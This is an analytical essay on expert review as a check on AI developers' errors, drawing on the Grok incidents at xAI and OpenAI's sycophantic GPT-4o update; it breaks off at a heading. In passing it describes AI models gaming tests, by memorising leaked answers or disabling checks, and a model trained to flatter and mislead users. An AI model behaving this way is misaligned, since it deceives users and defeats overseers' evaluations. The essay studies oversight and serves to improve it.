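# Human expert review as a check on errors by AI developers and overseers

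## What expert review is and how it can fail

Expert review is the examination of work or a decision by someone who has the skill to judge it and did not produce it. Scientific journals use it before publishing a paper, and hospitals use it when a senior radiologist audits a colleague's readings. AI developers (the companies that train and release AI systems) ask specialists to examine a model before the public gets it. Overseers, the bodies that test, audit or regulate developers, employ their own specialists to examine what the developers have done. Outside review is done by people whom the organisation under examination does not employ.

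Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. It also warns that oversight fails easily, and that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

Most research on human review is about people who watch a running system, such as a doctor who checks a program's reading of a scan. Experts who review a developer's work may instead check a training plan, test results or a decision to release a system. This kind of review is usually slower and involves more people.

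### Where mistakes arise

Suppose a company builds an assistant for pharmacists. In training, its engineers reward the model for answers that paid raters like. The raters can't check drug doses, so the model learns to state doses confidently whether or not they are right. In testing, the model scores well because some test questions leaked into its training data and it memorized the answers. Managers then release a version that differs from the one the testers examined. After release, a user reports a wrong dose for one drug, and an engineer corrects the model's answers about that drug, but nobody checks the others.

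A government body that tests the same assistant could choose the wrong test, such as tidy multiple-choice questions when pharmacists type hurried fragments. It could run a good test badly, for example through an account with a setting that cuts answers short, which makes the model look less capable than it is. It could also misjudge the company's evidence by accepting a report of 200 attempts to provoke dangerous advice without asking whether a pharmacist made any of them.

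*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government AI testers in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns about leaked questions and about providers who serve a degraded version of a model. It also says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out what a model can do is to adjust prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score.

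*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the weakness of developers' own evaluations to limited foresight and to incentives. Staff cannot anticipate every risk that a system poses to the outside world, and safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. More skilled staff would foresee more risks but face much the same pressure, and that is the main argument for outside review.

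### What counts as review

In an automated evaluation, software tests an AI system and scores the results without a person reading them. The pharmacy company might put 5,000 dosing questions to its model overnight and have a second model mark the answers. Such a test is easy to repeat and treats every model alike, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it valuable as a baseline. But automation encourages testers to measure whatever software can easily score, and a total score can hide odd behaviour. The model may have misread the instructions, found the answers online or disabled the check it was supposed to pass. In its guide, the network therefore advises testers to read transcripts, which are the full record of the questions and the model's responses, and to compare the software's marks with human marks on a sample. This reading counts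 as expert review of an automated evaluation when a skilled person who did not build the test does it.

User feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings and complaints, comes from the people a product serves. There is a huge amount of it, but it arrives mostly after release, and each user sees only their own conversations. A patient can report that an answer was rude but will rarely know that a dose was twice what it should have been, and may well prefer an answer that is confident but wrong.

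Expert review can also fail when the reviewer only clicks "approve". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether the reviewer has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision before it takes effect. If not, the approval is a "rubber stamp". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes findings on employers who use software to score job applicants. Most of these employers believed that their managers were making the decisions. However, the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates, which meant that the software had in practice rejected them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks any practical capacity for independent judgement. In such arrangements, a recorded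 approval is poor evidence that the reviewer could have changed the decision.

### From fault to correction

A review corrects an error only when five things happen in order:

1. The reviewer sees the relevant material.
2. The reviewer has the skill to recognise the fault.
3. The reviewer reports it.
4. The report reaches someone with authority over the decision.
5. That person acts.

Gaube and colleagues break oversight down in a similar way. The information must be available, the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly, and the overseer must have the power to intervene and a feasible way to do so at that moment. Their overseer can often intervene alone, as when a radiologist overrides a program's reading. A reviewer at an AI developer more often has to convince somebody else, so reporting and reaching someone with authority are separate steps here. *Human factors in escalating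 acute ward care* describes the rescue of a deteriorating hospital patient in similar terms, with staff having to detect the decline, communicate it and act on it.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant treats a child's weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms. For a drug dosed at 10 milligrams per kilogram, a child of 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 200 milligrams, but the assistant recommends 440. The automated evaluation missed this error because all its questions used kilograms. Before release, the company hires a paediatric pharmacist to review the model.

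She needs the right transcripts. If the company sends her only a summary with a score of 96%, or a sample of conversations from the kilogram-only test, she will not find the fault, however good she is. How much access she needs depends on the question. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside assessors who work inside AI companies, argues that judging the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models requires access like an employee's.

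A reviewer who knows the drug can read "44 pounds" and "440 milligrams" in a transcript and see that the dose is too high. A software engineer might see a polite, well-organised answer and move on. The reviewer's particular skill makes a measurable difference. In a randomised trial, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) found that papers improved when a statistician joined the clinical reviewers. Presenting the work better does little to make up for missing skill. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a new display of what an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had done. The participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

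Next, the expert has to report the fault. She might not, because she assumes the engineers already know or because an earlier complaint delayed a launch and made her unpopular. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and most had at some point kept a concern from a supervisor. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels, though a campaign document can't establish how common that fear is.

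An expert reviewer's report may land in a queue of 300 tickets under "answer quality", which a contractor will sort after the launch. Escalation means passing a warning up to someone with the authority to act on it, so a report waiting in that queue has not yet been escalated. Hospitals have studied this problem for years. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites rates of failure to escalate between 10% and 50%, which suggests that researchers do not all count the same thing. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a formal route for disagreements, with a documented tie-break and senior management at the end of it.

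Finally, the head of product reads the report on the evening before launch. He can delay the launch while the engineers fix the conversion and add questions in pounds to the test, or he can decide that few customers use pounds and launch anyway. If he launches, some children will get more than double the dose even though the pharmacist did everything right. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* mentions a hospital study in which staff recognised that patients were getting worse and passed the news on, but prompt action did not follow. Public inquiries into failing British hospitals have likewise described organisations ignoring concerns that employees raised over long periods.

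Much depends on whether the reviewer can only advise or also has the power to block, which is a formal right to stop or delay a decision. With that power, the pharmacist could hold the launch herself. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority that staff can use without reprisal. Protection from reprisal matters because, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), people may decline to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been correct. Some powers also have no effect when used. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these "pseudo-options" and gives the example of a stop button that does not work.

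Suppose each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did. The whole chain then succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. If only half of the recognised faults get reported and nothing else changes, that falls to 33%. A company can therefore employ excellent experts and still ship faults that those experts would have recognised. A customer cannot tell which step failed, because the wrong dose is the same in every case. Finding out requires internal records of who saw what, whom they told and when.

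### False approval and false rejection

False approval means letting through something that the reviewer should have stopped. False rejection means stopping something that should have gone through.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which evidence builds up until there is enough to justify stepping in. The threshold is partly a choice. A pharmacist who objects to every answer that departs from her reference book will miss few bad doses but delay many good answers. If she objects only to doses that could kill, she will delay very few answers but miss more harmful doses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both, she needs better information, more skill, or colleagues who do not make the same mistakes.

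False approvals are also easier to count than false rejections. They tend to surface, sometimes in a newspaper, while a good product that was never released draws no complaints.

Suppose 10 of 100 releases contain a serious fault. A reviewer who approves all 100 is right 90 times and delays no launches, but catches none of the faults. A perfect record of on-time launches therefore doesn't show that review works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems build and test, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing.

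An innocent explanation, though, is that engineers who expect a tough review may fix faults in their work beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a similar effect among the benefits of outside audits. An organisation can tell which explanation is right by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and the EDPS checklist both recommend doing this and recording how often reviewers override the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

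### The case against relying on people

Some people argue that human reviewers are slow, inconsistent and expensive, and that software may catch more errors. They have good evidence, most of it from scientific publishing. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found three or fewer of the nine. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

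Experts also often disagree with one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two trials at the AI conference NeurIPS in which separate committees judged the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of what the other had accepted. Review can also be slow and expensive. At major science journals, the median wait from submission to publication has grown to between 100 and 160 days. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* gives an older estimate of £1.9 billion a year for the worldwide cost of peer review.

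AI reviewers can now compete with human experts. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers for correctness, significance and evidence. On the combined measure, an AI reviewer running on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human on each paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71.

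Those 71 can't be compared directly with the three out of nine, because the papers and the errors were different. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, and a system that objected to everything would score very well on such a test. Systems also vary widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest caught more than half of even the subtle planted errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of the blatant ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

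All of this concerns journal papers, which differ from decisions to release an AI model. There is little evidence from working organisations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a research field that consists mostly of conceptual argument and controlled studies on artificial tasks.

The case for software is also strongest in the first steps, seeing the material and recognising the fault. A program that reads ten thousand transcripts overnight may well find the 440 milligrams before the pharmacist does. Someone with authority still has to receive the alert, believe it and hold the launch. The company could let the program block launches by itself, but would then need to know how often it raises false alarms.

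## One decision-maker or several, and the changes to Grok at xAI

A company with good reviewers still has to decide how many of them must agree before it acts. The makers of the pharmacy assistant could let one manager approve the release, require the pharmacist's approval as well, or hold a vote. These rules produce different mixes of false approvals and false rejections, even when everyone is equally skilled.

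### What happens when more people must approve

The economists Sah and Stiglitz set out the basic model in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In it, an organisation screens good and bad projects using people who sometimes misjudge them. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy any one reviewer can approve it. The model grew out of a comparison between central planning and free markets. If a planning ministry rejects an invention, that is usually the end of it, but an inventor refused by one bank can try another.

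Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of faulty releases and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If two reviewers must both approve a release, a faulty one gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A sound one gets through 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so false rejections rise to 36%. If either reviewer can approve alone, 36% of faulty releases get through and 4% of sound ones are rejected. A majority vote of three reviewers is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time for both faulty and sound releases.

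For 100 releases, 10 of which contain a serious fault, the averages are:

| Rule | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Faulty releases let through (of 10) | Sound releases stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Both of two | 4% | 36% | 0.4 | 32.4 |
| Either of two | 36% | 4% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.0 | 9.4 |

The majority of three makes fewer false approvals and fewer false rejections than the single reviewer, but takes three people's time. The best rule depends on how harmful each error is. If the two errors are equally bad, letting either of two reviewers approve works best here, because most releases are sound. Once a false approval is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false rejection, the majority of three does better. Requiring both of two reviewers to approve is best only when a false approval is more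 than 36 times as bad. Approving a double dose for a child could easily be that harmful, unlike approving a clumsy joke.

"Hierarchy" is a slightly misleading word here, because it means a chain in which everyone has a veto, as when a proposal must satisfy a junior employee, a manager and the chief executive in turn. If the chief executive can approve a release over everyone's objections, the model effectively has one reviewer, however many people give advice.

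### Shared blind spots

These figures depend heavily on the reviewers being independent. Two pharmacists who trained together and read the same kilogram-only transcripts will probably both miss the error with pounds. Such an error is a shared blind spot, which several reviewers miss because they have the same training, data or assumptions.

If the two reviewers effectively share one judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the false approval rate when both must approve is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%, three times the earlier 4%. The false rejection rate falls from 36% to 28%, because the reviewers disagree less often.

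Hiring more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. If a third reviewer joins, and all three share one judgement half the time, false approvals fall only from 12% to 10.4%, while false rejections rise to 34.4%. No number of reviewers can bring false approvals below 10%, because in half of all cases the whole group is wrong as often as one person. The same applies to AI models, which also tend to make some of the same mistakes as each other.

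Voting has this problem too. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven.

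The theorem reverses when voters are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right only 35.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 31.7%, so it would be better to ask one person. Skilled reviewers are rarely that inaccurate in general, but they may well be when the evidence in a particular case misleads them.

Secret ballots do not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because the voters have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot, noisy room. Votes could be treated as independent given those shared circumstances, but some circumstances mislead most voters, which breaks the condition that voters are right more than half the time. The entry therefore rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge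 groups become infallible, but defends the more modest idea that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

Suppose reviewers all see the same evidence, which is fair in 90% of cases and misleading in the other 10%. If each reviewer is right 85% of the time when the evidence is fair and 35% of the time when it is misleading, each is right 80% of the time overall. A panel of a thousand, deciding by majority vote, would get almost every fair case right and almost every misleading case wrong, so it would be right about 90% of the time. Three fully independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, would do about as well. A company that wants to catch more faults might therefore gain more by giving a few reviewers different evidence than by enlarging the panel.

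### A test on mutual funds

Most organisations can't check the model against their own record, because they never learn how the projects they rejected would have turned out. Mutual funds can, because a stock that a fund did not buy still has a price. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used this to study 609 funds, which made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. Of these funds, 324 had a single manager, 233 had several managers who decided jointly, and 52 had several managers who could each buy stocks alone.

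To measure errors, Csaszar drew 100,000 random portfolios for each fund from stocks the fund had recently held. He then compared the fund with its random portfolios on two measures, the losses on stocks bought and the gains missed on stocks not bought.

The results fitted the model. Funds whose managers could each buy alone bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. They also bought more losers and missed fewer winners. These differences in errors were modest, about 0.15 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. Funds with one manager fell in between, as the model predicts, but Csaszar could not statistically distinguish them from funds that required agreement.

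When Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, all three structures had about the same total, roughly what picking stocks at random would produce. He suggests this is why most funds use one manager, the cheapest arrangement. For a fund, missing a dollar of gain is as bad as losing a dollar. Where false approvals do more harm than false rejections, as they may for an AI model that gives medical advice, Csaszar recommends requiring agreement.

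The study was observational. Csaszar had only one snapshot of how the funds were organised, from December 2007, and funds so rarely change their structure that he could not compare the same fund before and after. Structure and the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 2% of the variation in errors, though stock returns are so unpredictable that any effect is notable. The effect appeared in purchases, which managers discussed, but not in sales, which they described as semi-automatic. That is what one would expect if the approval rule was responsible.

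Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes later research in which fund teams with more equal decision-making had higher returns than hierarchical teams. This goes further than Csaszar's finding that structure changed the mix of errors but not the total. Neither result applies very directly to AI companies, because a company cannot take back a harmful image that thousands of people have already copied in the way that a fund can sell a bad stock the next morning.

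### The case for one decision-maker

One person can decide in an afternoon, without having to schedule a committee meeting. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) lists the working hours a committee uses as one of its drawbacks. When a decision turns out badly, everyone knows who made it if only one person was in charge. One person can also keep a product coherent, whereas a committee may approve compromises that nobody would have chosen alone.

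A single skilled expert can also be more accurate than a committee. An expert who is right 95% of the time does better than a majority of five people who are each right 80% of the time. It takes seven such people, all judging independently, to do better than the expert. If the members of a committee share most of their judgements, or merely copy its most senior member, the company gets little more than one opinion.

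Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI and also runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, manages in this spirit. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk sets deadlines he expects to miss half the time. Musk also holds "skip-level" meetings, in which the people below his direct subordinates report to him without preparation, so that nobody can make the news sound better first. These meetings could let warnings reach him through fewer people. thezvi accepts that such urgency sometimes gets results, but argues that a leader who loves people when they deliver and hates them when they don't will get worse information from them.

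Speed matters most when a company needs to stop something. Letting one person halt a release is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't justify letting one person approve a release over objections. A company can require several approvals to launch and only one objection to pause, and some developers have committees that can delay a release. Responsibility also stays clear under this arrangement, as long as the company records who approved what.

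When one person is in charge, much more depends on how capable that person is. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. A very capable leader appoints other capable people, while a poor one can keep appointing poor managers for years.

### Unapproved changes to Grok

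xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers posts on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was still called Twitter. Like most chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each user's message. A single added sentence can alter Grok's answers to everyone, so a change to the prompt deserves review just as a change to the software does.

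In February 2025, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. He added that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

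It happened again three months later, on 14 May, when Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a reply about attacks on farmers. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full, somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to direct Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company said that the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had got around the existing code review, in which colleagues check a change before it takes effect.

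xAI promised to do three things. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems had missed. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* confirms that the company did publish the prompts, which few of its major competitors had done.

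The new checks addressed the right problem. Because employees could skip review, xAI had unintentionally created what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, in which anyone with the right access could approve a change alone. If 20 people have such access, and each has a 1% chance of making a harmful change in a given year, the chance of at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The system should block any change that lacks a second person's approval, a technical fix that takes fairly little work.

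But xAI had already been warned in February. Reversing that one change was a bit like correcting the pharmacy assistant's answers about a single drug. Either the code review existed in February and failed twice, or xAI introduced it afterwards and it failed within three months. Users were the ones who noticed, and they could complain only after Grok had started giving the answers. Public prompts let outsiders spot a bad instruction sooner, but outsiders can't stop it from taking effect, and they may see nothing wrong when the fault lies elsewhere in the system.

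VentureBeat pointed out that xAI did not name the person responsible or say exactly what had changed and how it got through. In May the phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, in a joking reply to a user, and a chatbot has no special knowledge of who did what inside the company that developed it. The person's seniority matters quite a lot. A junior engineer evading review would show that access controls were weak, but a required second approval might have changed nothing if colleagues would not have dared to refuse the person.

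In July 2025, Grok made racist remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI attributed the behavior to an update to its own software rather than to an employee acting without approval. Stricter rules about who may edit the prompt do little to prevent faults in changes the company intended to make. Catching such faults requires a reviewer to test how the updated chatbot behaves, preferably someone who does not share the assumptions of the engineers who wrote the update.

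The failure had commercial consequences, at least for a while. According to Banker's *Белият дом връща xAI в надпреварата за многомилиардни AI контракти* (2025), a Bulgarian article based on leaked material, xAI lost its place among potential suppliers of AI to the US government in July, but the White House later asked for it to be reinstated. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, that month. The Verge noted that xAI took more than a month to publish the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Outside experts therefore could not examine the card before the public had the model.

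### The image scandal

Around 30 December 2025, people on X began using Grok on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of real people. A speaker in a PBS discussion said the practice had turned child sexual abuse material and revenge pornography into a meme. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* puts the total at more than 1 million sexualised images, including fakes of real women and minors.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. It reports that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual, possibly illegal, images of children or celebrities. A source told KEYT, a local television station, that employees had also raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content.

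These accounts come mostly from anonymous people, some of whom may have left on bad terms. Musk has said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Still, several sources agree that the warnings went up the management chain. If they are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and reported it, and their warnings reached someone with authority who did not act on them.

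Musk seems to have worried about the opposite error. Another source with knowledge of the situation at xAI told KEYT that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that, at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around that time, three members of xAI's small safety team announced that they were leaving, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. According to The Independent, Musk reportedly told engineers to emphasize sexual features that would keep users coming back, and by February Grok ranked sixth among free iPhone apps in the United States, far higher than in December.

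In the model's terms, Musk treated false rejections as serious errors and false approvals as minor ones. He may have been right that earlier filters blocked many harmless pictures. But the company gained the users, while most of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to appear in the pictures. A single decision-maker who weighs the two errors this way will approve such a feature even with perfect information, so better evidence from the safety team would probably not have changed the outcome.

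Heise's *Media report*, a summary of the Post's investigation, says that xAI had only two or three people working on preventing serious harm for most of 2025, while competitors such as OpenAI had several dozen. The Verge also cites Australia's online safety regulator, which said that after Musk's takeover X laid off 30% of its trust and safety staff worldwide and cut its number of safety engineers by 80%.

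After the scandal broke, xAI said it would block sexualised images of real people in countries where such images are illegal, and tried to hire more safety staff. Outsiders then checked the result. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" on 22 January. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, reports that nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues to test Grok. In private use, it still produced sexualised versions, even after the reporters warned it that the person had not consented. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, according to Branch (2026) in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*. These outsiders were independent of Musk, unlike his staff, but they could only examine a product that millions of people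 already had.

### Musk's argument against safety departments

In February 2026, xAI's safety staff appeared to be gone. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, quotes two anonymous former employees. One said "Safety is a dead org at xAI" and explained that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the company, that engineers put their work straight into the live product, and that for a long time there was no human review.

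Only one of the two said that xAI had dismissed the team, and both had already left the company. Their account also seems to conflict with xAI's statement in May 2025 that it had a code review process, though both could be true if engineers routinely ignored the process. Other evidence supports their account. Field found no safety team on the new organisation chart that Musk shared. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety, announced his departure that same week.

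When thezvi posted some of these quotations online, Musk replied that there was no such team because "everyone's job is safety". In his view, a separate safety department is fake, has no power, and exists to calm outsiders. He wrote that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams, yet make the safest car and the safest rocket.

Part of this is a serious argument, since a separate department can let engineers feel that safety is somebody else's problem, and a department without power can produce reports that change nothing. The events at X and xAI support him on that point, because safety staff issued repeated warnings and did not prevent the scandal. But the reported reason is that management, including Musk, did not act on the warnings. thezvi asked whether xAI's earlier safety department had been a fake one. If it was, Musk could have given it power instead of doing without it.

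Whether "everyone's job" works depends on what everyone is allowed to do. If any employee could stop a release, xAI would have an extremely strict version of what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, with very few false approvals and very few launches. If any employee could launch, it would have a polyarchy, which lets through far more faults. The former employees describe something close to the second arrangement, with Musk in charge. One told Field that many decisions about what to release were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk, and the other said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". People in such a chat can see what their boss thinks before they give an opinion, so even many people may add very little independent judgement.

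The comparison with Tesla and SpaceX is also inconclusive. thezvi replied that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance, but gave no source. An environmental, health and safety team usually protects factory workers rather than checking the cars. thezvi also disputed that Tesla makes the safest car, but based this on asking four chatbots, which is weak evidence. A better reply uses Musk's own example of Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. NASA had to certify Dragon before its astronauts flew on regular missions, so outside experts could reject it and Musk could not overrule them, whereas Grok had no such reviewer.

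Removing internal disagreement does not seem to have made xAI especially coherent. One of Field's sources said that its leaders often disagreed about which features to prioritise and that infighting sometimes stalled progress. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, was on pause after its leader left within weeks of his appointment. xAI did release products quickly, but depending on one person's favour also caused problems.

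### Who can overrule whom

A lone employee who evades review and a chief executive whom nobody can overrule may both put a bad change into a product, but the remedies differ. The company already has people who would reject the employee's change, so it only needs to make sure they review it. Software can require a second approval, logs can record who changed what, and a manager can discipline anyone who evades review. These measures work because someone in the company has authority over the employee.

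None of these checks binds a chief executive who can order the engineers to change the software, replace the second approver or dismiss the safety team. He can read the reviewers' objections and launch anyway. Even if 50 experts advise him, he alone approves the launch, so the rate of false approvals stays at the 20% of one such reviewer. Staff who expect punishment for disagreement will also tend to report his own opinion back to him, so he may believe that several people have checked a decision when in effect only he has. For review to bind him, someone he cannot dismiss, such as a regulator or a board with a truly independent majority, must have the power to block his decisions.

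Musk has since accepted some of this in writing. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI, which SpaceX had agreed to buy that February. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to "empower an internal team" that makes sure safety controls work and problems get fixed. The companies also promised to hire an independent outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee both. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that SpaceX and five other companies had agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. None of its four main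 commitments explicitly gives the team, the auditor or the committee the power to block a release.

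## The GPT-4o update: experts heard and overruled

OpenAI had much more review in place than the former xAI employees describe at their company. But in April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, despite doubts among some of its own expert testers. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, researchers' term for flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

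The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). For this New York Times investigation, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

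Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Four kinds of check

OpenAI put each new version of the model through four kinds of check before launch:

| Check | What it examined | Formal power to block | Result in April 2025 |
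|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | None described | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experienced model designers | How the model came across in real use | None described | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics like suicide and health | Yes | Among the best of the candidate versions |
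| Small user trials | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | None described | Users liked it |

OpenAI says only its safety evaluations could block a launch, and even among those, it used the tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a launch. The blocking tests did not cover flattery because they mostly focused on users who want to do harm, while flattery usually hurts the user being flattered.

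OpenAI ran no tests before launch that specifically measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the lack of such a test astounded some AI experts, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

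A thumbs-down is a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5. The signal from users gives the honest answer 5 points and the flattering one 9. If the users' signal has 25% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 7.25 to 6. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5. Two changes that each moved 25% of the weight to the users' signal would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would reverse the result.

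These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's account is similar. Its engineers test many small adjustments independently and then combine them. Each of the main changes in this update had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

Training had pushed the model towards answers that users like, and the user trial then measured whether users liked its answers. A good result was therefore likely, and it gave OpenAI little information about flattery. The hands-on testers judged the model by something other than its popularity, so their errors probably depended less on how it was trained.

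### What the expert testers noticed

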